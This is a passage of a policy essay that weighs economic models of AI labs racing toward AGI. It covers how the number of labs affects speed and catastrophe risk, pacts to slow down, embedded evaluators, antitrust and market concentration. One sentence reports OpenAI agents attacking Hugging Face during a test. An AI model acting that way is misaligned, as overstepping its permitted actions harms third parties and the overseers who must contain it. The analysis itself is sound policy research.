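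If the industry's total resources stay fixed and more firms share them, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed. This raises both total speed and the chance that AGI causes doom when it arrives. A merger of two frontier labs would lower both.

The model also has a critical market size, the number of firms beyond which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that achieves it. Firms race even beyond that point. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, doom means a loss of 300 for every firm, and the chance of doom is 20 percent when two firms race. The winner's expected value is then 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. If five firms raced and the chance of doom rose to 40 percent, it would be −60.

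Each of the five firms would then prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that quit would lose its one-in-five chance of the prize and would still suffer if another firm caused doom. Dziuda gives this reason in an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school. According to the account, it could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions to build it.

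In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous if the number of firms exceeds the critical size. With fewer firms, AGI becomes less dangerous, because they may use the extra resources to work on safety as well as capability. Dziuda concludes that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain.

This argument directly supports concentration, but it also implies that some cost-raising rules could reduce safety. If only a few labs are racing, a tax on computing would delay AGI but could make it more dangerous, because labs would have fewer resources and would cut their safety work along with everything else. A rule that made labs spend the same money on safety tests shouldn't have this problem.

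The result about fragmentation also assumes that the total pool of resources stays fixed. If a frontier lab closed and its rivals hired its researchers and rented its chips, that assumption would roughly hold. If its investors moved their money into real estate instead, the pool would shrink. And if the frontier labs got chips from companies that had never been trying to build AGI, such as application startups, the labs would have more resources than before and AGI would arrive sooner.

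Even in this model, outcomes depend on more than the number of firms. The economists find that a government project that put safety first could improve outcomes, even though it would add a competitor, by encouraging the private firms to be more careful.

### When two rivals are worse than five

A year earlier, one of the three had published a model in which extra competitors help (Polborn 2025, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*). In the model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown level they trigger a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest player's choice, so a player who is stricter than the others gives up strength without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players choose equally loose restrictions.

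A single developer would choose a safer level of strength because it has nobody to beat. With two developers, each can gain a lot by being slightly stronger than the other. With five, a small gain in strength is less likely to beat everyone, while dying in a catastrophe is just as bad as before. So the danger jumps when a second developer enters, then declines as more join.

Polborn works out an example in which risk rises in proportion to looseness. If N is the number of players, π is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how reliably the stronger player wins, the chance of catastrophe is:

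1 / {1 + [N²/(N − 1)] · (1 + π/N)/(α·π)}

If π = 0.1, the value of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. In this example, the chance of catastrophe depends far more on α, which measures how decisive a small advantage is, than on the number of players. With α = 3, the chance is 6.7 percent for two players, 6.1 percent for three and 4.5 percent for five. With α = 30, it is 42, 39 and 32 percent.

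In this model, a rule that reduced three frontier labs to two would make the world less safe, though one that left a single lab would make it safer. But the formula describes the safest equilibrium, and complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too. The level also depends only on the player who most wants to win, so a new competitor helps only if it isn't more eager than the others. The model assumes that the unknown threshold is the same for every lab, so two labs at the same level are no more dangerous than one. If each lab can make its own mistakes, each additional lab adds a risk that the model ignores.

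In the first of the two papers that Polborn wrote or co-wrote, a firm gives up nothing to loosen restrictions. In the second, moving faster uses resources that could have gone to safety. The second seems closer to how labs work, since researchers and chips assigned to one job aren't available for another. But letting an AI agent act without approval looks more like the first.

### Deploying too early, or waiting for somebody else

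Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. The first to release gets a larger share of the market. Release also shows publicly whether the system is safe, and each firm can learn from the other's release because they use similar technology.

When the system is fairly likely to be safe, two competing firms can both release earlier than they would if they maximized their joint profit, as merged firms would. As the chance that it is unsafe rises, each firm can instead wait for the other to take the risk, so fewer release than would maximize their joint profit. If the danger is high enough, neither firm releases in the first period, whether they compete or not.

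A large first-mover advantage makes a premature release more likely. Similarity between the two firms' systems does too, because if one firm's system is safe, its rival's probably is as well, and the firm will want to have released first.

Choi and colleagues also show why leaving one firm in the market doesn't guarantee caution. A lone firm's interests match the public's only if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does equals the ratio of the benefit its customers keep to its profit. Suppose a lab pays for a fifth of the harm it causes, and its customers gain two dollars for each dollar of profit. The first ratio is four and the second is two, so the lab will release sooner than it should, even without a rival. Raising its liability, rather than reducing the number of labs, would fix that.

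The model covers when a firm releases a system, not how fast it develops one, and it compares two firms deciding separately with two deciding jointly instead of varying the number of firms. It is mainly useful here as a warning that competition makes labs hurry only under some conditions.

### A race with numbers in it

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) comes closest to giving an answer in months. It models a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N labs chooses what share of its computing to devote to making AI more capable. Faster research usually makes a catastrophe more likely because it leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up.

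A lab deciding whether to arrive one month sooner compares a cost with two gains.

Speeding up adds danger. Let V be the reduction in total hazard over the takeoff if every lab delayed by one more month. Each of the N labs accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so a lab that alone speeds up by a month adds V/N to the total.

The lab's first gain is getting its money sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate, r. The second is a better chance at the prize. Every surviving lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize worth Π. When all N labs are level, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and a month's lead raises that chance by κ·(1/N)·(1 − 1/N), where κ measures how much being early matters. Multiplying this increase by Π and dividing by the lab's expected value, Π/N + B, gives the second gain as a fraction of that value: κ·[(N − 1)/N]·Π/(Π + N·B).

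The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the gains. Multiplying both sides by N gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

V = N·r + κ·(N − 1)·Π/(Π + N·B)

A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay removes at least this much hazard. Under a common rule that set the same research share for every lab, the labs would take all the hazard into account and none would gain a lead, so the minimum would be only r. The formula also gives r when N = 1, so a lone lab would go as slowly as labs under a common rule.

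Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075, and the prize at three times B. The hurdle is then 5.0 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four.

| Scenario | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
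| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These are scenarios, not forecasts. Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75 percent for three labs, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing on research. The model shows how things change from that starting point when a lab joins or leaves, but not whether the starting point is right. He cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk from AI are 5 to 10 percent. He also tries a starting point of 25 percent, where a common rule would reduce the risk to 3.8 percent. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose the research share he assumed.

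Even if the model's assumptions hold, losing a lab is a poor way to slow down. Going from three labs to two cuts the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common rule on all three cuts it by 69. A common rule that added only a year would still cut the risk slightly more than losing a lab.

If the prize depended half as much on arriving early, the risk would be 49 percent with all three labs still racing. Making it easier for customers to switch to a later model might reduce how much the prize depends on arriving early.

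Safety requirements also reduce risk, though labs offset part of the reduction by moving faster. In the baseline, each lab spends 5 percent of its computing on safety. If a rule raised that to 25 percent, the three labs would feel safer going faster and would put all of the remaining 75 percent into capability research. The risk would still fall to about 54 percent, almost exactly what it would be if one lab left, leaving two, and there were no such rule.

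#### If each lab brings its own danger

The table assumes that when all labs go at the same speed, the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on how many there are, so each of two labs accounts for half of it and each of four for a quarter. When a fourth lab joins, the other three each become responsible for a smaller share of the hazard and so care less about it.

That is a strange thing to assume about physical risk. A new lab doesn't make OpenAI's models safer. Gan uses the assumption to isolate the strategic effect, and also tries the alternative, in which every lab adds the same hazard however many others there are. A lab then always counts the same amount of its own danger, and the hurdle becomes:

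V = 3r + 3κ·(1 − 1/N)·Π/(Π + N·B)

With the same numbers as before, this gives about 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 percent for three, 8.0 percent for four and 7.5 percent for five. The number of labs now has nearly no effect on speed, and beyond three labs the effect reverses, because each lab's chance at the prize is now smaller and a month's lead improves it by less. Total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five, but mostly because there are more places where something can go wrong.

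The claim that fewer labs would be *safer* therefore survives the change much better than the claim that they would be *slower*.

#### Why complete openness slows labs down

If every lab published its capabilities findings immediately, all labs would work from one shared frontier. One lab's extra research would advance every lab equally, so it would give that lab no lead and no better chance at the prize. The extra research would also raise the danger at the shared frontier, and the lab would weigh all of that danger against earlier arrival. This would remove both forces that push the hurdle above r, so labs would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule.

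This is nearly the opposite of the usual worry that openness speeds everyone up. It is also far from what labs do now. Releasing a finished model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, shares much less than publishing every result as it comes in. Gan notes that a delayed release gives the publisher a head start, and that labs would have a reason to speed up again on any research they kept private. The only danger in the theoretical model is that labs lose control of their AI, so it leaves out misuse by criminals who read the published findings.

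The result is still relevant to costly rules, because those rules could discourage labs from publishing. A lab that might be liable for what others do with its research has a reason to keep that research secret, and secrecy makes a lead possible.

### Leaders and followers

N in these formulas is the number of labs that can win the race, and American frontier laws put their heavier duties on those same labs. If Mistral or Cohere closed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be racing one another. SB 53 is therefore unlikely to cause the fall from 75 to 53 percent.

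A follower can still affect how fast the leaders go, most obviously by threatening to overtake them. In Gan's formula for the prize, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by the same factor. For one leader and one follower, the formula gives the leader's gain from another month of lead, compared with what it would gain from that month if the two were level.

| Follower's distance | Gain with κ = 0.075 | Gain if being early counted four times as much |
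|---|---|---|
| Level | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months behind | 95% | 49% |
| 12 months behind | 82% | 10% |
| 24 months behind | 49% | under 1% |

If being first matters only moderately, a company a year behind puts almost as much pressure on the leader as an equal would, so removing it could slow the leader down. But if the first company takes nearly everything, one a year behind has already lost, and its departure would change very little. So the closer AI is to winner-take-all, as some people describe it, the less a rule that removes followers would slow the race.

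In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each decide when to stop developing for good, while the risk of disaster rises with the more advanced firm's technology. A firm without competition would stop once the percentage increase in profit from continuing no longer exceeded that risk. If the firm has a rival and each can immediately see when the other stops, the frontier advances at least that far. It advances further only if the rival's technology raises the leader's percentage gain from another step, and a change in how much the leader earns is not enough by itself.

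Suppose a cheap follower takes a fifth of the leading lab's income whatever the leader does. The leader is poorer, but an advance that would have raised its profit by 10 percent still raises it by 10 percent, so it will stop improving its AI at the same point as it would without the follower. If the follower instead takes customers only when its AI is nearly as good as the leader's, the leader can win them back by moving ahead, which gives it a reason to keep improving.

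Open developers probably take more customers when they get close, since few people will pay for a closed model if a free one is as good. The effect on the pace of development depends on how quickly they catch up. For example, a leading model might earn an extra $1 billion a month until a free model matches it, and a successor might cost $3 billion to develop. With no free rival, the old model keeps earning and the lab can take its time. If free models catch up in six months, a successor earns an extra $6 billion, so the lab makes money by developing one every six months. If they caught up in one month, a successor would earn $1 billion, $2 billion less than it cost, and the lab would stop developing them.

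On these numbers, a rule that drove open developers away would slow the leaders if it removed followers six months behind, but speed them up if it only lengthened the followers' lag from one month to six. The UK estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in cyber capabilities looks more like the first case. The example leaves out the labs' ability to cut costs, keep customers by other means, or raise money from investors who don't mind losses.

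Followers also affect the leaders' resources. When a mid-sized lab closes, the leaders are the most likely to buy its chips and hire its engineers, which would speed up frontier development. But an application startup that closes stops paying the lab that supplied its model, so that lab has less to spend on training, which would slow development down.

A follower racing at full speed doesn't always force the leader to do the same. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart. Safety research advances steadily, and danger begins only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is great enough, there is an equilibrium in which a leader that isn't too far past the safe level pauses and lets the follower catch up, because a disaster would end its own profits too. If the danger is small, the leader keeps racing. In between, either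 outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Researchers can check such models by having players act out a race. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play companies choosing between safe and unsafe development, in games with two to five players. Adding competitors had no single effect, and the pattern varied from one AI model to another. Some of the AI models could recite the rules but miscalculated the payoffs, so the results are weak evidence about AI agents and even weaker evidence about firms.

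### Foreign labs in the count

An American rule can remove American competitors, but Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba would stay in business. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals. On his figures, going from three American labs to two would cut the risk from 75 to 53 percent. If one Chinese lab were also in the race, the same loss would take N from 4 to 3 and cut the risk only from 81 to 75 percent. The case for tolerating a more concentrated American industry is therefore much weaker for somebody who believes that China is a serious competitor, and that belief is also a common reason for wanting American labs to go fast.

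Other models treat countries as the players. Tan's *The Suicide Region* describes a race between the United States and China, each trying to pre-empt the other despite the risk of catastrophe. On that view, there are two racers however many frontier labs America has. Two is also the worst number of racers in Polborn's model, where the pace depends on the racer that most wants to win. If that racer is a foreign government, a rule that reduced the number of American labs would not slow the race.

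Whether a foreign lab counts as a competitor to an American lab depends partly on the American lab's customers. American banks and hospitals may refuse to use a Chinese model however good it is, so a lab that sells mostly to them could ignore Chinese labs such as Moonshot, while one that sells programming tools around the world could not. An American lab that mainly fears China's military uses of AI would care about Chinese progress even if it never lost a sale.

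The effect also depends on how the foreign lab makes progress. If it learns mostly from the leaders' papers and models, it will slow down when they do, but if it does its own research, it will catch up. Suppose American labs made no progress during waits of 90 days, the longest that Amodei has suggested. A Chinese lab that was six months behind and kept advancing would catch up after two waits. The rule would then have added a competitor at the frontier, even if it had also driven out an American one.

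## Whether fewer labs can agree more easily to slow down

In Gan's model, a common rule for three labs reduced the risk of catastrophe about three times as much as removing one of them did. Having fewer labs might therefore help mainly by making a common limit easier to agree on. Some heads of labs say they want such a limit. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement," as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*.

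### Why each extra firm makes an agreement harder

Economists usually study promises like this with a repeated game, in which the same firms meet repeatedly and any of them can break its word. In the standard version, n identical firms agree to charge a high price and split a total profit of M each period, so each earns M/n. A firm that secretly charges slightly less takes all the customers, and nearly all of M, for one period. Then the others find out and cut their prices until nobody makes a profit.

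Let δ be what a dollar received next period is worth to a firm today. A firm that keeps the agreement forever gets:

(M/n) · (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (M/n) / (1 − δ)

A firm that cheats gets M once and nothing afterwards. It will keep its word if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

For an agreement between two firms to hold, each must value a dollar next period at 50 cents or more today. The minimum rises to 67 cents with three firms and 83 cents with six, because each extra firm reduces the reward for keeping the agreement but not the reward for cheating.

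Firms can pass this test easily at ordinary interest rates. If they discount the future by 10 percent a year, six of them could keep the agreement as long as they would catch a cheater within about 1.9 years. The number of firms matters more when the future is uncertain. If each period brings a 30 percent chance that one lab wins the race outright and makes the agreement worthless, δ can't be higher than 0.7, so at most three labs could keep the agreement.

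*Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reports an experiment in which people played firms in markets of two, three, four or five. Everyone in a market could earn more if they all held back production. Pairs sometimes did so. Groups of three tended to produce about as much as theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate, and groups of four or five never colluded. Some of the larger groups produced so much that the market was close to fully competitive.

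If labs behaved the same way, cutting their number from three to two might make slowing down much easier, while cutting it from ten to six might hardly help. None of the rules discussed so far seems likely to leave only two frontier labs. But the experiment is better evidence about firms that copy one another's restraint without communicating than about firms that negotiate. The heads of AI labs publish essays, meet at the White House and can hire the same inspectors, which should help a larger group agree.

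### How a pact on speed differs from a price cartel

A firm that cheats on price loses its advantage once its rivals cut their prices too. A lab that secretly trains faster still has the better model after its rivals find out. To allow for this, suppose a cheater goes on earning a fraction w of the total profit in every period after the others retaliate. The condition becomes:

δ ≥ (1 − 1/n) / (1 − w)

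| Number of labs | Minimum δ if the cheater's lead disappears | Minimum δ if the lead stays worth a fifth of total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.80 | No agreement holds |
| 6 | 0.83 | No agreement holds |

When a lasting lead is at stake, three labs would find it as hard to keep an agreement to slow down as six firms would to keep an ordinary price cartel, and five labs couldn't keep one at all. This is probably the best theoretical reason to want few labs.

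Another difference makes a pact on speed easier to keep than one on price. A firm that cheats on price hurts its rivals and benefits its customers, but a lab that cheats on speed may also cause a disaster that ruins the lab itself, so it has a reason to hold back even if nobody would punish it. Retaliation is more dangerous, though, because labs would presumably punish a cheater by racing, which endangers everyone, rather than by cutting prices as firms do.

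*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help AI companies cooperate on safety: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, little to lose if others don't reciprocate, little to gain from cheating, and large shared losses if everybody cheats. The number of companies affects some of these conditions, though it isn't one of them. For example, it is easier to trust two rivals than nine.

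### When two labs would hold back

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how dangerous AI has to be before two firms that care only about profit will pace themselves, advancing no faster than safety research does. To illustrate their conditions with invented numbers, suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit by 30 percent a year, equal progress by its rival lowers it by 25 percent, and safety research moves at half of full speed.

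When both firms race, each firm's profit grows by about 5 percent a year. If both slow to half speed, each gives up 2.5 percentage points of growth, but a firm that slows down alone gives up 15. Suppose there is a constant yearly chance of disaster whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If that chance is below 2.5 percent, the firms won't pace themselves forever, because even slowing down together loses more than it saves. If it is above 15 percent, racing forever isn't stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did. Between those two levels, either racing or pacing can persist, and an agreement is most useful there because it can change which one the firms expect.

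One of their examples falls in the middle range. For two firms that start level, pacing together is worth about 16 percent more to each than racing together. But a leader races, because slowing down while its rival kept racing would leave it about 1.5 percent worse off than racing would.

In this model, the leader loses its lead by pacing, because the follower catches up before the two advance together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." A deal that preserved every lab's position would suit Anthropic, which Karpf describes as currently winning the race, much better than it would suit a lab in fourth place. The followers would have a reason to refuse it or cheat.

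#### Hidden progress

Because labs can't see what a rival hasn't released, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before each firm learns what the other has built. A firm that cheats can race for the whole delay and keeps the resulting lead even if its rival then races too. With the same invented numbers and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, their formula gives the longest delay at which the two firms would keep pacing.

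| Yearly chance of disaster | Longest delay a pact can survive |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | None, because the firms race anyway |
| 3 percent | 6 months |
| 4 percent | 19 months |
| 8 percent | 6 years |
| Over 15 percent | Any delay |

These rates of profit growth are low for AI. If every rate in the example, including the chance of disaster, were five times as high, the delays would be a fifth as long, so a six-month delay would become less than six weeks.

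The model also assumes that a system is harmless until its developer deploys it. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, so hidden progress can be dangerous even before it gives anyone a commercial lead.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay. Amodei proposed the same thing in September and called it the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Two labs with evaluators might keep a pact more easily than two labs without them, and perhaps five labs with evaluators could too.

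### What labs need to know about one another

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops developing can't restart. If every firm sees immediately when another stops, none will go past the point where a firm would rather stop than advance alone. The last firm still developing would stop there, so the second-to-last can stop knowing that the last will follow. The same reasoning extends to any number of firms. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for two firms and explain how the proof extends to more.

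With perfect information, restraint in this model doesn't require fewer firms. But the reasoning depends on every firm being rational and knowing that the others are too.

Endless racing can also become stable when news of a stop arrives late enough, and how late depends on the danger. In one of the paper's examples, with time measured in years, a race would end in disaster after one year on average. Racing until disaster can then persist only if news of a rival's stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. When the danger is that obvious, even very poor monitoring is enough to prevent this, provided the firms trust each other to be rational.

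Without that trust, better monitoring can backfire. Suppose each firm in the same example thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop.

- If news of a stop takes more than about 28 months on average, two willing firms can still stop at the same moment, because waiting for proof would be too costly.
- If news takes between 7 and 28 months, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither ever stops.
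- If news takes less than 7 months, a firm can afford to stop first, because a willing rival will soon see it and follow.

Limited monitoring, such as an annual audit, could therefore do more harm than none. This result comes from one set of numbers, and it disappears when there is more trust.

The number of labs matters most for trust, because the frontier would keep advancing if even one lab were unwilling to stop. Suppose each rival has a 90 percent chance of being willing to stop, independently of the others. The chance that all of a lab's rivals are willing is then 90 percent with one rival, 81 percent with two, and 59 percent with five.

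Knowing whether a rival has kept its promise is different from knowing how good its models are. *Racing to the Precipice* found that a race is usually more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that this holds only when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Labs that discover they are far apart will compete less, but labs that discover they are close may cut corners to get ahead. When small leads matter less, the drop in competition outweighs the corner-cutting, so public knowledge of capabilities reduces the risk.

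An evaluator could in principle avoid the bad effect by reporting only whether a lab had obeyed a limit. For example, it could confirm that the lab had waited 90 days before using a new model for research, without revealing how good the model was. This is harder if the limit is on capability, because rivals would learn exactly how capable a lab's model was from a report that it had reached the limit.

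### What the labs have proposed

Amodei's September essay outlined three steps. First, each lab would admit embedded evaluators. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favorably, and Fudenberg and Koh also count Hassabis as a supporter. Within weeks, the heads of four leading developers had endorsed the general idea.

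They then signed a weaker agreement. On September 29, six companies joined President Trump in announcing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." As Gan points out, the accord leaves every lab free to choose its own speed.

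The accord is weak evidence that six companies can agree to slow down, since none of them had to give up much. It could still help a later agreement, because outside auditors who already know a lab's systems could check whether it was obeying a speed limit, if their contracts allowed it. Open Magazine also reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force.

Nvidia also signed, which makes the competitors harder to count, because it sells chips to the other signatories and doesn't compete with them for the same prize. A slowdown might reduce its sales, but its sales records could help inspectors find a lab that was buying more computing power than it had declared.

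By November 30, Amodei was asking for speed limits in law. He still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. If they are right, a lab that slows down alone puts itself at a real disadvantage and gives the world very little extra time.

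Altman and Brockman proposed capability limits the same day. Labs would raise the limit in stages, after showing they had adequate safeguards for the next limit. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A lab could then stay under the limit by making its model much better at hacking or research without making it much better at predicting text.

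Only two labs disagreed here, and both wanted a limit. Even a small group of labs has to choose what to measure, and each may prefer the measure that leaves it the most room under the limit. But two labs can probably settle such a dispute faster than ten.

### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law may prevent labs from agreeing to slow down, even if they want to. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by competitors to delay better products looks a lot like one. Courts condemn price fixing without asking whether it did any good, but they judge most other agreements between competitors by weighing the effects on competition, an approach called the rule of reason.

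Labs may not be able to defend an agreement to slow down by showing that it would make people safer. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that cheap engineering could endanger the public. One of the anonymous experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this decision may prevent courts from accepting safety benefits as an excuse for reduced competition.

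The Chamber, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption from Congress, and many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. For example, labs could describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to sue. Guidance is easier to change than a statute if the technology changes. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another thought it would be better to regulate frontier developers directly.

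Antitrust lawyers worry about agreements like one made by three carmakers. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement. It made the public less safe, and it lasted about five years, which suggests that a small group can keep an agreement to limit technical progress.

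Earlier in 2026, some senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The effort apparently involved Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, so no exemption in it had become law. How much any exemption would help depends on its wording. One that only let labs share safety test results would still leave them exposed to antitrust liability if they agreed on when to train or release a model.

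Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an exemption a ruse. Even someone who thinks the labs are sincere has reason to be careful, because the conditions that help them agree on speed also help them agree on prices. In the simple repeated game, both agreements depend on exactly the same condition. Labs that discussed release dates would learn when each could expect new competition. A slower schedule would also let each lab charge high prices for its existing model for longer, even if the labs never discussed prices.

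A government could reduce this danger by setting the limits itself and having evaluators report to it instead of to the other labs. The labs could then follow a limit set by Congress without exchanging plans or making an agreement with each other.

### Outsiders and the alternative of a law

Developers outside a pact are also a problem, because they can catch up while the members hold back. The members would then have to persuade them to join, stop them, or speed up again. Amazon and Mistral didn't sign the White House accord, and neither did any Chinese lab. Cohere's Aidan Gomez has called the large labs' safety campaign anti-competitive, so he seems unlikely to join a pact.

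An open developer outside an agreement to slow down could make it especially hard to maintain. If Moonshot released a model as good as the members' best, anyone could run and improve it, so persuading Moonshot to stop would no longer be enough. The members could try to hold outsiders back by denying them chips, cloud computing or research, but a cartel would do the same to keep out competitors.

A pact can survive an outsider catching up. If the outsider fears disaster as much as the members do, it may slow down once it has drawn level, as the follower does in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to firms. By late November, however, Amodei could point only to early steps between the two countries, such as a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and neither country had accepted a limit on speed.

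Costly rules are a poor way to deal with outsiders. They leave foreign developers in business, and although they might drive out small American developers, Congress could order those developers to obey a speed limit instead.

A law also changes the incentive to cheat, because labs no longer have to punish one another. If breaking a speed limit would earn a lab $2 billion and inspectors would catch it 80 percent of the time, a fine of more than $2.5 billion would make cheating unprofitable, regardless of the number of labs. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small. So would the EU's maximum of 3 percent of revenue, which is $600 million for a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue. The power to block a model's release would probably deter labs more than any fine in current AI laws.

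The number of labs still affects how hard a law is to enforce. A regulator might find enough experts to place a team inside each of five labs, but not inside each of two hundred companies. A size threshold would limit how many companies the regulator has to supervise without driving the others out of business, though it would still have to watch for anyone below the threshold who was approaching the frontier.

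## The harms of a frontier held by a few firms

If costly rules left three labs at the frontier, and those labs agreed to slow down and did so, critics could still object that the arrangement hurts people, for instance through high prices or a lab that dominates the government. They could also object that nobody should hold so much power without being accountable for it, even if they use it well. Critics of AI rules usually make the first objection, which is the only one of the two that evidence can settle.

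### What scale does without any rules

AI might be heading for monopoly even without costly rules, so the rules are to blame only for the concentration they add. Training a leading model is very expensive, while answering one more question costs very little, so one company might serve everybody more cheaply than two could. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, add that customers tend to stay with the provider they know, and that a lab can use its best internal models to build the next ones faster. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), the market tips toward monopoly once user feedback and AI-generated training data matter enough to a model's quality.

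Goldstein and Salib disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). Labs now improve their models mostly by having them practice on problems with checkable answers, so a lab with more users gains little from their data. Following the leaders is also cheap. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, and less than two years later DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million, though that figure leaves out the research behind it. New companies can reach the frontier if they have enough money. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months of its founding.

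Cheap imitation restrains the leading firms only while a product six months behind is slightly worse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a forecast by Davidson that gives a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three recent years did. If that happened, a firm six months behind would be selling a far worse product, and imitation would stop restraining the leaders when their lead mattered most.

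For now, the market for models looks fairly open. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the sum of squared market shares for each stage of AI production. American agencies call a market highly concentrated when this sum exceeds 1,800. Model usage scores about 1,150, equivalent to roughly nine firms of equal size, and cloud computing scores 1,410. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because one company makes them all, but no AI safety law caused this concentration.

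The usage figure makes the market look somewhat more competitive than it is, since it counts every model people use. A customer who needs the best models has three or four suppliers. Closed labs also collect nearly all the revenue, so a concentration index based on revenue would probably be higher. But high concentration doesn't prove that a firm can overcharge, since a firm can also win customers by offering a better product.

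### Prices and innovation

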